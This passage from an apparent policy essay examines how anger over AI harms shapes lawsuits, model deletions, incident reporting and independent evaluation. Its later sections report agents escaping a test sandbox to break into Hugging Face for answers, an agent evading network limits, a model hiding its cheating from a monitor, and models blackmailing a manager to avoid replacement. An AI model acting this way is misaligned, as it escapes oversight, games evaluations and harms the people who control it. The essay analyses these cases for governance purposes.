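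The state also objected to ChatGPT's human manner, including its use of the first person. If the court restricted this, people might blame the chatbot less, because they tend to blame an AI more when it seems human.

None of these proceedings had produced a judgment against OpenAI by early December 2026:

| Proceeding | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigation of OpenAI | Still open in September, with more subpoenas planned |
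| State's civil suit | A federal judge returned it to state court in September |
| Motion for a temporary injunction | Filed on 28 September, with no reported ruling |
| Proposed law on AI companies | No published bill; the next regular legislative session starts in March 2027 |
| Ikner's murder trial | Postponed from October 2026 to June 2027 |

Mealey's report *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) covers the transfer to state court. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* gives the legislative timetable, and Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026) gives the new trial date.

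Florida elects its attorney general, so Uthmeier's speeches are some evidence of what a politician expects voters to like. He evidently thought they would accept a chatbot being called a murderer figuratively, with a company as the defendant in court. The case also shows that people may want another culprit even when there is an obvious human one. Ikner could face the most severe penalties in Florida law, but Uthmeier still wanted OpenAI to answer for its part.

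### Other cases against chatbot companies

California sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), the state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could put the public at risk. Florida's suit makes similar claims, including public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or disturbs the wider community. The two states' attorneys general are from different parties, but both blame the developer. California's concern about what the models could do is also about safety, since nobody can deserve punishment for a disaster that has not happened.

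A lawsuit over an attack in British Columbia has a stronger basis for blaming people at OpenAI. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people there and injured dozens, and the family of a badly wounded victim sued OpenAI. Months before the attack, OpenAI had banned the account of the alleged shooter, who then opened another. Michigan Public cites a Wall Street Journal report that the first account alarmed employees enough that they considered calling the police, but the company decided against it. If that report is right, the family can blame people at OpenAI for seeing a warning and deciding not to call the police, without having to prove that a chatbot can be guilty of anything.

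The lawsuits against Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, show that a bereaved parent can blame both the software and its makers. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Florida in 2024 after long conversations with one of its chatbots. Garcia said the app had "abused and preyed on my son", and in the same statement demanded accountability from the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed their technology. She sued all of them that October.

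Garcia's words support Mulligan's idea that victims blame the apparent cause of their suffering. But she wanted damages and safer products, and later asked Congress for stricter rules; she did not ask for satisfaction from the chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product, the point OpenAI now disputes. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms.

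In December 2024, two families in Texas alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. They asked the court to take the service offline until the company could show that it had corrected the defects. This was a demand to make the system safe rather than to punish it, since the service could return once it was fixed.

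In December 2026 a group of 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies for safeguards but did not ask for penalties. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Character.AI and other companies, asking that chatbots refuse to help with illegal guns and enter a crisis mode if a user combined an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intentions. They wanted this mode to stay on even if the user claimed to be role-playing. They also wanted humans to review the most dangerous conversations and report serious threats.

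The prosecutors' letters say that chatbots have sometimes encouraged people to pull the trigger, an accusation as strong as Uthmeier's, but their proposals aim to prevent further deaths. Because a prosecutor's job is to seek punishment, the letters are good evidence that people can blame a chatbot without wanting to punish it. The prosecutors may still want penalties later if the companies refuse their proposals.

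### The school at Minab

During the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir system that helps analysts choose targets, and Maven had helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Investigators have not yet established what Maven did in the school strike, so its role is disputed.

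Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, based on US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These reported failings were largely human, although the headline makes the AI sound like a traitor. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

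Each of these accounts suits the people giving it. An official can share the blame with a machine, Palantir can point to the intelligence, and Anthropic can point to the human who approved the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, bereaved families cannot tell whether to blame an officer, a contractor or both. They can be angry without knowing who was at fault, but compensation or a safer targeting process would require a clearer answer.

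### Driverless cars

A driverless car is a better candidate for punishment than a chatbot in one respect, because it has a body that people can attack. One of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but according to federal investigators, its software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

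A person who drove like this might face prosecution, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver, an Uber employee, who received the only criminal punishment. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state within days because the software was unsafe. Uber quickly reached a settlement to compensate Herzberg's husband and daughter, and later sold its whole driverless-car business.

In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then began to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet. Although the human driver had hit her first and fled, the public argument soon focused on Cruise.

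California's motor vehicle agency suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The dispute was partly about a meeting at which Cruise failed to tell officials clearly that the taxi had dragged the woman. Its employees had relied on a video to show this, but investigators hired by the company found that connection problems had interfered with the playback.

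Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the taxi pull over. Its chief executive resigned, and the company reportedly paid the injured woman millions of dollars. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal officials a false report. The recall dealt with the fault in the cars, the fine punished what people at the company had told the authorities, and no court had to decide whether the taxi was guilty of dragging the woman.

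The attacks on cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, look more like revenge on a machine. People in Chandler, near Tempe, attacked its test vans at least 21 times in about two years. In August 2018, Roy Haselton pointed a revolver at one. He told police that he hated the vans and mentioned that Uber had killed someone. So he was angry with Waymo over a death caused by another company's car, much as people in experiments judge all AIs by the actions of one. But Haselton also said he had been trying to scare the van's human safety driver, so the threat was aimed at a person.

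Another Chandler resident, Erik O'Polka, repeatedly tried to run the vans off the road. He said one had nearly hit his son, and he objected to Waymo using his neighbourhood for experiments. His complaints were about the company and safety, even though he directed his aggression at the vans.

Later attacks fit the idea of punishment less well. In February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo car, and someone set it on fire with a firework. A Waymo car had slightly injured a cyclist in the city four days earlier, but there is no good evidence that the crowd was avenging him. In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The cars were easy targets because they had no drivers, and some protesters thought the police could use footage from the cars' cameras as evidence. Someone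 could attack a car for either reason without thinking it had done anything wrong.

The response was more orderly in October 2025, when a Waymo car killed KitKat, a shop cat popular in San Francisco's Mission District. Local people made a shrine to him, and Jackie Fielder, who represented the area on the city's governing board, called for letting county voters decide whether driverless cars could operate there. She was asking for control over a company's service in general, not for the destruction of the car that killed KitKat, although a pet's death might seem likely to prompt that demand.

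### Deleting, blocking and withdrawing systems

Authorities have sometimes acted against the AI system itself. In the clearest examples, the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has ordered several companies to destroy models. Most of the other measures blocked people in one country from using a system but left it running elsewhere.

| System | Action | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
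| Face-recognition models built by the photo app Ever | The commission ordered deletion in 2021 | Misleading users about the use of their photos |
| Algorithms built by the children's weight-loss app Kurbo | The commission ordered destruction in 2022 | Collecting children's data without parents' consent |
| Face recognition in Rite Aid pharmacies | The commission ordered deletion and a five-year ban in 2023 | Failing to prevent false accusations of shoplifting |
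| Replika, a companion chatbot | Italy's data protection authority blocked it in 2023 | Risks to children and vulnerable people |
| ChatGPT | The same authority blocked it for about four weeks in 2023 | Unlawful data collection and no age checks |
| Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it for a few weeks in 2026 | Sexualised images of real people |

In the Ever and Kurbo cases, the commission wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have used. Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued that a company should lose the algorithm as well as the data. Taking away the algorithm for this reason is closer to confiscating a thief's gains than to executing an offender. A model built from the same photos with the users' permission could have stayed in use, regardless of its behavior.

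The Rite Aid order had more to do with the system's behaviour. The system had matched innocent customers to pictures of suspected shoplifters, and staff followed or searched some of them, including an eleven-year-old girl. Deleting the models removed that danger, and the ban stopped Rite Aid from installing another system. Although the order targeted the software, the commission blamed the company for failing to test the technology and train its staff.

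Italy let ChatGPT return once OpenAI had explained its use of data more clearly and added an age check, and Indonesia and Malaysia restored Grok after promises of better safeguards. These conditions suggest that the governments were using access to their citizens to change the companies' behaviour. Medieval church courts also ordered pests such as weevils to leave, but they did not offer to let them return if their behaviour changed.

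In January 2026 news outlets reported that Grok had expressed deep regret for creating a sexualised image of young girls. The chatbot wrote the apology because a user asked for one, and it wrote a defiant refusal to apologise when another prompt asked for that. Because users could get either response by asking for it, the apology gave victims little evidence that Grok understood what it had done. Musk meanwhile warned that users who made illegal images with Grok would face consequences, which moved the blame from his company's software to its customers.

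Microsoft similarly withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, after it began posting racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release. The company apologised for the messages, but also blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a weakness. Removing Tay quickly protected other users and Microsoft's reputation. It may also have satisfied an angry public, but that does not make it a punishment, since companies also withdraw products that nobody is angry with.

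A government can force the withdrawal of an AI model purely for security reasons, because of what someone might do with it, just as it can restrict the export of a missile that has never hurt anyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the withdrawal as part of the government's emerging control over who can access powerful AI. The withdrawal was not punishment in Hart's sense, which requires an actual or supposed offender.

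Some people have asked for models to be destroyed. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles, and asked the court to order the destruction of the GPT models that incorporated them. American copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, so the newspaper was using an existing remedy to protect its property, not accusing the models of a moral wrong. But the case shows that people may ask for deletion when a court can order it, so it is risky to infer from the relief families request that they would never want a model deleted.

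The public can also defend a model. GPT-4o, which Florida accuses Altman of releasing too hastily, featured in several lawsuits over suicides. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a campaign by users who described it as a friend or partner. If a court had ordered GPT-4o deleted as a punishment, it would have faced users mourning the model as well as the bereaved families.

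## How demands for punishment could distort safety governance

Angry people can push authorities towards measures that visibly punish someone but leave the cause of the harm in place, or that make the next failure harder to find. If a court had ordered OpenAI to delete GPT-4o, for example, some bereaved parents might have felt relief, but whether other children were safer would have depended on what OpenAI did next.

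### Removing the system but not the fault

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models, running as many separate agents, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers to look for the test's answers. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses the incident to ask whether developers' repairs fix a fault or only hide it.

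Deleting the main model, an obvious punishment, would have left much of the problem in place. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a shared message board. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI did not realise that the intruders were its own agents until Hugging Face announced the break-in. A new model, trained in the same way and given the same test on the same machines, might well have done something similar. On 20 September another agent got round network restrictions during training, and OpenAI stopped training its strongest models, as it had after the July break-in.

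Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the model as on a company's procedures and norms, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo tests models for a living and wants more access to AI companies, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

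Removing a system can still be worthwhile because it ends the immediate danger while engineers look for the cause. The prospect of losing a valuable model also gives developers more reason to fix their procedures. Removal works best when the authority sets conditions for the system's return, as Italy did with ChatGPT, and works badly if everyone assumes that nothing more needs to be done.

### Destroying the evidence

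A model's weights are evidence because investigators can give the model the same request again, change the wording, and compare its answers with those of earlier versions. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, set out the questions that outside investigators should answer after an incident of this kind and the access they might need.

In the pharmacy example, suppose a court ordered the model deleted a week after the patient's death. Investigators could no longer find out whether the model always approved the lethal combination, or only when the pharmacy's own software cut off the end of a long list of medicines. If the software was at fault, the pharmacy could install a new model and kill another patient the same way.

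No court-ordered deletion is known to have ruined an investigation into an AI system, but a railway accident shows how quickly evidence can disappear. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, in eastern China, and forty people died. Within about a day the authorities had dismissed three senior railway officials, and workers had buried part of the wreckage beside the track. Officials said the burial helped the rescue, but many people suspected a cover-up. The dismissals did not satisfy the public, who also wanted to know why the trains had collided. Public anger helped to save the evidence, as the authorities dug the wreckage up again after an outcry. The official inquiry later blamed faulty signalling equipment and poor management.

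A court can also punish a developer without destroying anything useful. It could order the developer to withdraw the model from every service and leave a copy with a trusted third party until the investigation ends. Storing the copy would cost little. But keeping a copy prolongs the harm if the model should never have existed, for example because it was built from children's data without their parents' consent.

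### Why a company might keep quiet

Punishing the company avoids both of these problems but creates another. Suppose a company discovers that its AI system has caused a serious incident, and nobody outside the company knows. If the incident becomes known, the company pays a penalty, F. If the company hides it, there is a chance, q, that somebody finds out anyway, and the company then pays F plus an extra penalty, C, for hiding it. Assume the company cares only about its expected penalties.

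Disclosing costs the company F, while hiding costs it q(F + C) on average. It discloses only if F is less than q(F + C), so C must exceed F(1 − q)/q.

If F is $10 million and q is 0.2, C must exceed $40 million for hiding the incident to cost more on average than disclosing it. At exactly $40 million, a company that hides the incident has a one-in-five chance of paying $50 million. That averages $10 million, the same as the cost of disclosure.

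| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Extra penalty needed if F is $10 million | Extra penalty needed if F is $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | $180 million |
| 20% | $40 million | $80 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 80% | $2.5 million | $5 million |

Public anger mostly raises the penalty for causing harm. If voters persuade a legislature to double that penalty, the legislature also has to double the penalty for hiding harm, or some companies that would have come forward will keep quiet.

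Leniency for companies that come forward instead reduces how large C, the extra penalty for hiding, must be to make disclosure cheaper. If a company that comes forward pays only $5 million, while one that is caught still owes the full $10 million, C needs to exceed only $15 million. If the company that comes forward pays less than $2 million, disclosure is cheaper even with no extra penalty for hiding.

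Real companies are more complicated. Employees may leak the story out of conscience, and lost customers may cost more than any fine. Also, since C punishes a company for hiding what it has found, its lawyers may advise it not to look very hard for problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence of this from insurance against cyberattacks, where companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and conceal technical findings that could prove negligence.

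The calculation leaves out that penalties also give companies a reason to prevent incidents. With no penalties at all, a company might report every failure without fixing any. The law has to penalize hiding a failure much more heavily than reporting one, while still penalizing carelessness enough to deter it.

### Investigation without blame in aviation

Aviation has tried to solve this problem by separating investigation from punishment. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, administers the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and Annex 13 to the treaty contains the rules. The main rule is that an investigation's only aim is "the prevention of accidents and incidents", not to apportion blame or liability (quoted in Desjardin, 2020, *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*). Each country must have an investigation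 authority independent of its aviation regulator.

Annex 13 also lets a country that lost many citizens in a crash appoint an expert, who may visit the scene and receives the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Other rules restrict the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation. After its 2013 assembly, ICAO set up a group of experts to strengthen these restrictions. Prosecutors and families can still bring cases, but they may have to find their own evidence.

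Annex 13 mainly concerns events that authorities already know about. To learn about near misses, which could have killed people but didn't, authorities depend on someone volunteering the information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

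The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976.

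After a 2001 Danish law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity may not explain the whole increase. Reports also prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but better engines, radar and cockpit warnings also helped, so it is hard to say how much protected reporting contributed.

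*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the European Union's 2014 regulation on aviation reporting as evidence that a law can require people to report without punishing those who do. The regulation requires officials to remove identifying details and follows a principle called "just culture", which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are grossly negligent or deliberately break the rules.

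### What AI reporting rules protect

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text published by the law firm Sidley, the bill exempts these reports from the state's public-records law and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from developers that break the rules.

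The exemption makes disclosure somewhat less damaging to a company, because reports do not automatically reach journalists. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver for those who come forward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If an incident would cost a company $10 million once it became known, and hiding it risked only one additional $1 million penalty, a company trying to minimize its expected costs would disclose only if the chance of discovery were above about 91%.

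LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what the reports will lead to, and that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harms above a high threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. There is little evidence yet of how the system works, because the Office of Emergency Services has until 1 January 2027 to send the legislature its first annual report on incidents (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

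Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate these reports from liability and set up independent investigators, as in aviation. It warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

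Reporting rules are also weak on near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares rules across jurisdictions, treats whether the law covers near misses as a separate test from whether it requires reports at all. Hochberg thinks existing duties may not cover near misses or failures that later training has hidden. The most useful AI reports might be warnings before a disaster, like the one United's pilots could have sent to TWA.

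### What independent evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators could raise the chance that a hidden failure comes out. In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside the company. Anthropic admitted a team from METR. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI chose METR, Apollo and two other groups, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms vary:

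| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Sensitive information in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them | In a recent review, whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether important findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; also what employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently | How the removals affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |
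| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

The details come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo's statement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's right to explain its working conditions was an essential part of its agreement, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

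These terms leave room for criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

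The evaluators still see mostly what the company shows them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and only those on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce will give its full findings, including those the public can't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

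Employees are the other likely source of disclosure, and they may have become more cautious. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026. They say in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their incidents. Evaluators have little legal protection because SB 53 does not shield them from retaliation.

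AI evaluation therefore compares poorly with aviation. Aviation rules protect a pilot who admits a mistake and make the investigator independent by law, whereas the AI agreements mostly protect a company's information, and the company chooses the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reasonably defends some secrecy on the grounds that certain details would help criminals or competitors. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Unlike an accident investigator, who can apply well-tested engineering, an AI evaluator often has to make a judgment that other experts would dispute if they could see the evidence.

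### When the model learns to hide

Penalizing a model during training can have a similar effect to penalizing a company. If developers lower a model's score whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they may teach it to avoid being caught. In an experiment Hochberg describes, a model kept cheating after prolonged training but stopped revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. He recommends fixing the tests that reward cheating and rewarding the model for honestly reporting that it cannot do a task.

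The evidence is mixed, however. Hochberg also re-examined 266 published training runs, looking for models that passed a visible test but failed hidden ones. Such models were less common where the penalties were higher. This suggests that penalties can work, but the lower rate of detected failures doesn't prove that fewer failures occurred.

The threat of deletion may also affect how models behave. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers, placed in a fictional company and told that they were about to be replaced, sometimes tried to blackmail the manager responsible. Researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Later that year, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Its reasons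 included the risk that models will act to avoid being shut down and the possibility that their interests matter morally. If models have such interests, deletion could be a real punishment, and a court would need to ask whether the model deserved it.

### Vivid deaths and larger risks

People tend to get angry about deaths they can picture, and may overlook larger dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result. People could make a similar mistake with driverless cars. If these cars crash less often than human drivers, banning them after one horrifying death would lead to more deaths, but nobody could tell which deaths the ban had caused.

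With AI, legislators may concentrate on preventing a repeat of the most recent tragedy and neglect other risks. Rules that stop a chatbot from discussing guns with a troubled teenager could save lives, but they would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The record so far is more encouraging. California passed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from AI, although no AI system had killed fifty people or done a billion dollars of damage. Florida first acted in response to a shooting, and within months it asked a court to restrict the development of new models. A death can draw attention to a wider problem, particularly if somebody has already drafted a remedy. Parliament was able to replace the deodand in 1846 partly because a bill to compensate families was ready.

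### Breed bans and shark culls

Nobody has yet banned or deleted enough AI models to measure the effect on safety, so responses to dog and shark attacks provide better data. Britain passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 after an outcry over several attacks, including one on a six-year-old girl. The Act banned pit bull terriers and three other types.

Dog bites went on rising. Tulloch and colleagues found in 2021 that hospital admissions for them in England had increased from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15.0 in 2018. This does not prove that the ban failed, because the number of dogs and hospitals' admission practices may also have changed, and admissions might have risen further without it. Comparisons before and after a ban are more informative, but they disagree:

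- In Odense, Denmark, a 2010 ban on 13 breeds had no detectable effect on the number of people who went to hospital with bites.
- In parts of Manitoba, Canada, that banned pit bulls, hospital admissions fell from 3.5 to 2.8 per 100,000 people a year.
- In Catalonia, admissions fell from 1.8 to 1.1 per 100,000 over about a decade in which new laws made owners of listed breeds get licences and insurance. These laws regulated the owners as well as the dogs, so the breed list may not deserve the credit.

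Supporters of breed bans can reply that bites are the wrong measure, because most bites come from ordinary breeds and a ban could prevent a few deaths without much changing the total number of bites. But deaths are so rare that it would take many years of data to tell whether a ban prevents them.

Breeders can also get round a list of banned dogs by producing a new type. The 1991 Act did not name the American XL bully, a large dog bred partly from pit bulls, and it later became popular in Britain. In September 2023, the day after two dogs killed a man, Ian Price, in Staffordshire, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised to ban the XL bully. A law that banned an AI model by name would have the same weakness, because the developer could train a similar model and give it a different name.

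Culling sharks after attacks has a poor record. After a shark killed fifteen-year-old Billy Weaver in Hawaii in 1958, the state killed 4,668 sharks over the following two decades. A 1994 review by Wetherbee, Lowe and Crow found no measurable effect on the rate of attacks. Western Australia set baited hooks off its beaches in early 2014, after seven deaths in just over three years. The hooks caught 172 sharks but no great whites, the species that officials suspected in most of the deaths. The state almost certainly did not kill the sharks responsible, and participants in Goodwin and Benforado's experiments cared whether the authorities had killed the right shark.

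Durban, in South Africa, is the best counterexample. Sharks killed seven people there between 1943 and 1951. The city installed nets in 1952 and has had no fatal attack at its netted beaches since. The nets work largely by catching and killing sharks, so they are a kind of permanent cull where people swim. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a change. Killing dangerous animals can make people safer if it continues for long enough and reaches the animals that pose the danger, but public pressure for quick action does not ensure either.

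### What anger can achieve

Officials often ignore a known problem until public anger forces them to act. In 1937 an American company dissolved a new drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. No law required the company to test the medicine for safety, and the government could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed within a year of the deaths and required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

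Similarly, NPR reports that in 2026 Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of this promise but is glad it exists. Hochberg notes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about another incident, in which the company's agents took over a German wiki forum, for weeks before the press revealed it. Publicity achieved more than goodwill in these cases, and a regulator that promised companies complete secrecy would give up the pressure that publicity creates.

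Protection from blame can also shelter negligence. In 2007 Southwest Airlines found that it had been flying 46 aircraft without compulsory inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It told the FAA under a programme that spares airlines from penalties if they report a violation and correct it at once. But Southwest kept flying the planes for several more days, with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, and six of them had cracks. The airline faced no penalty until two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, after which the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

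Lord Denman had a similar worry in 1846, when he defended the deodand as the only security against reckless conduct. If a reform removes the threat of punishment without replacing it, careless companies benefit most.

### Answering anger without losing information

Compensation should come quickly, without the family first having to win a long argument about fault. A fund that pays regardless of who was to blame also prevents blame leakage from reducing a victim's damages. The University of Michigan's hospitals offer some evidence that openness and payment can reduce conflict. In 2001 they began admitting mistakes to patients and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that lawsuits fell afterwards from 2.1 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. There was no comparison hospital, and claims may have been falling elsewhere, but admitting mistakes did not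 produce the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers might have feared.

Compensation does not establish what happened, so serious cases also need a public inquiry. Families should be able to question the developer and the deployer, and the inquiry should publish its findings even if no one committed a crime. British law already separates investigating what happened from deciding who is liable, since a statutory inquiry cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. This separation can be painful for bereaved families. The inquiry into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, published its final report seven years later, before prosecutors had charged anyone over the fire itself. Many of the bereaved had been waiting for both the report and criminal charges. An AI inquiry would need deadlines, and prosecutors should be free to gather their own evidence during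 the inquiry.

After a serious incident, the developer and deployer should automatically have to keep the weights, logs, test results and internal messages, and give a copy to an independent custodian. A regulator could still take the system out of service the same day. The public would see that somebody had acted, and investigators could run the model again in a secure setting.

Penalties should be highest for concealment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, under which a company pays less, or nothing, if it finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith cases get no discount. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better with such incentives, and favours compulsory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users. With the figures used earlier, halving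 the penalty for a company that comes forward would cut the extra penalty needed for concealment from $40 million to $15 million. Protecting employees and evaluators who report problems would lower it further by making discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery rose from 20% to 40%, an extra $2.5 million would be enough. The discount should end if the company keeps running a system it knows is dangerous, as Southwest kept flying its planes.
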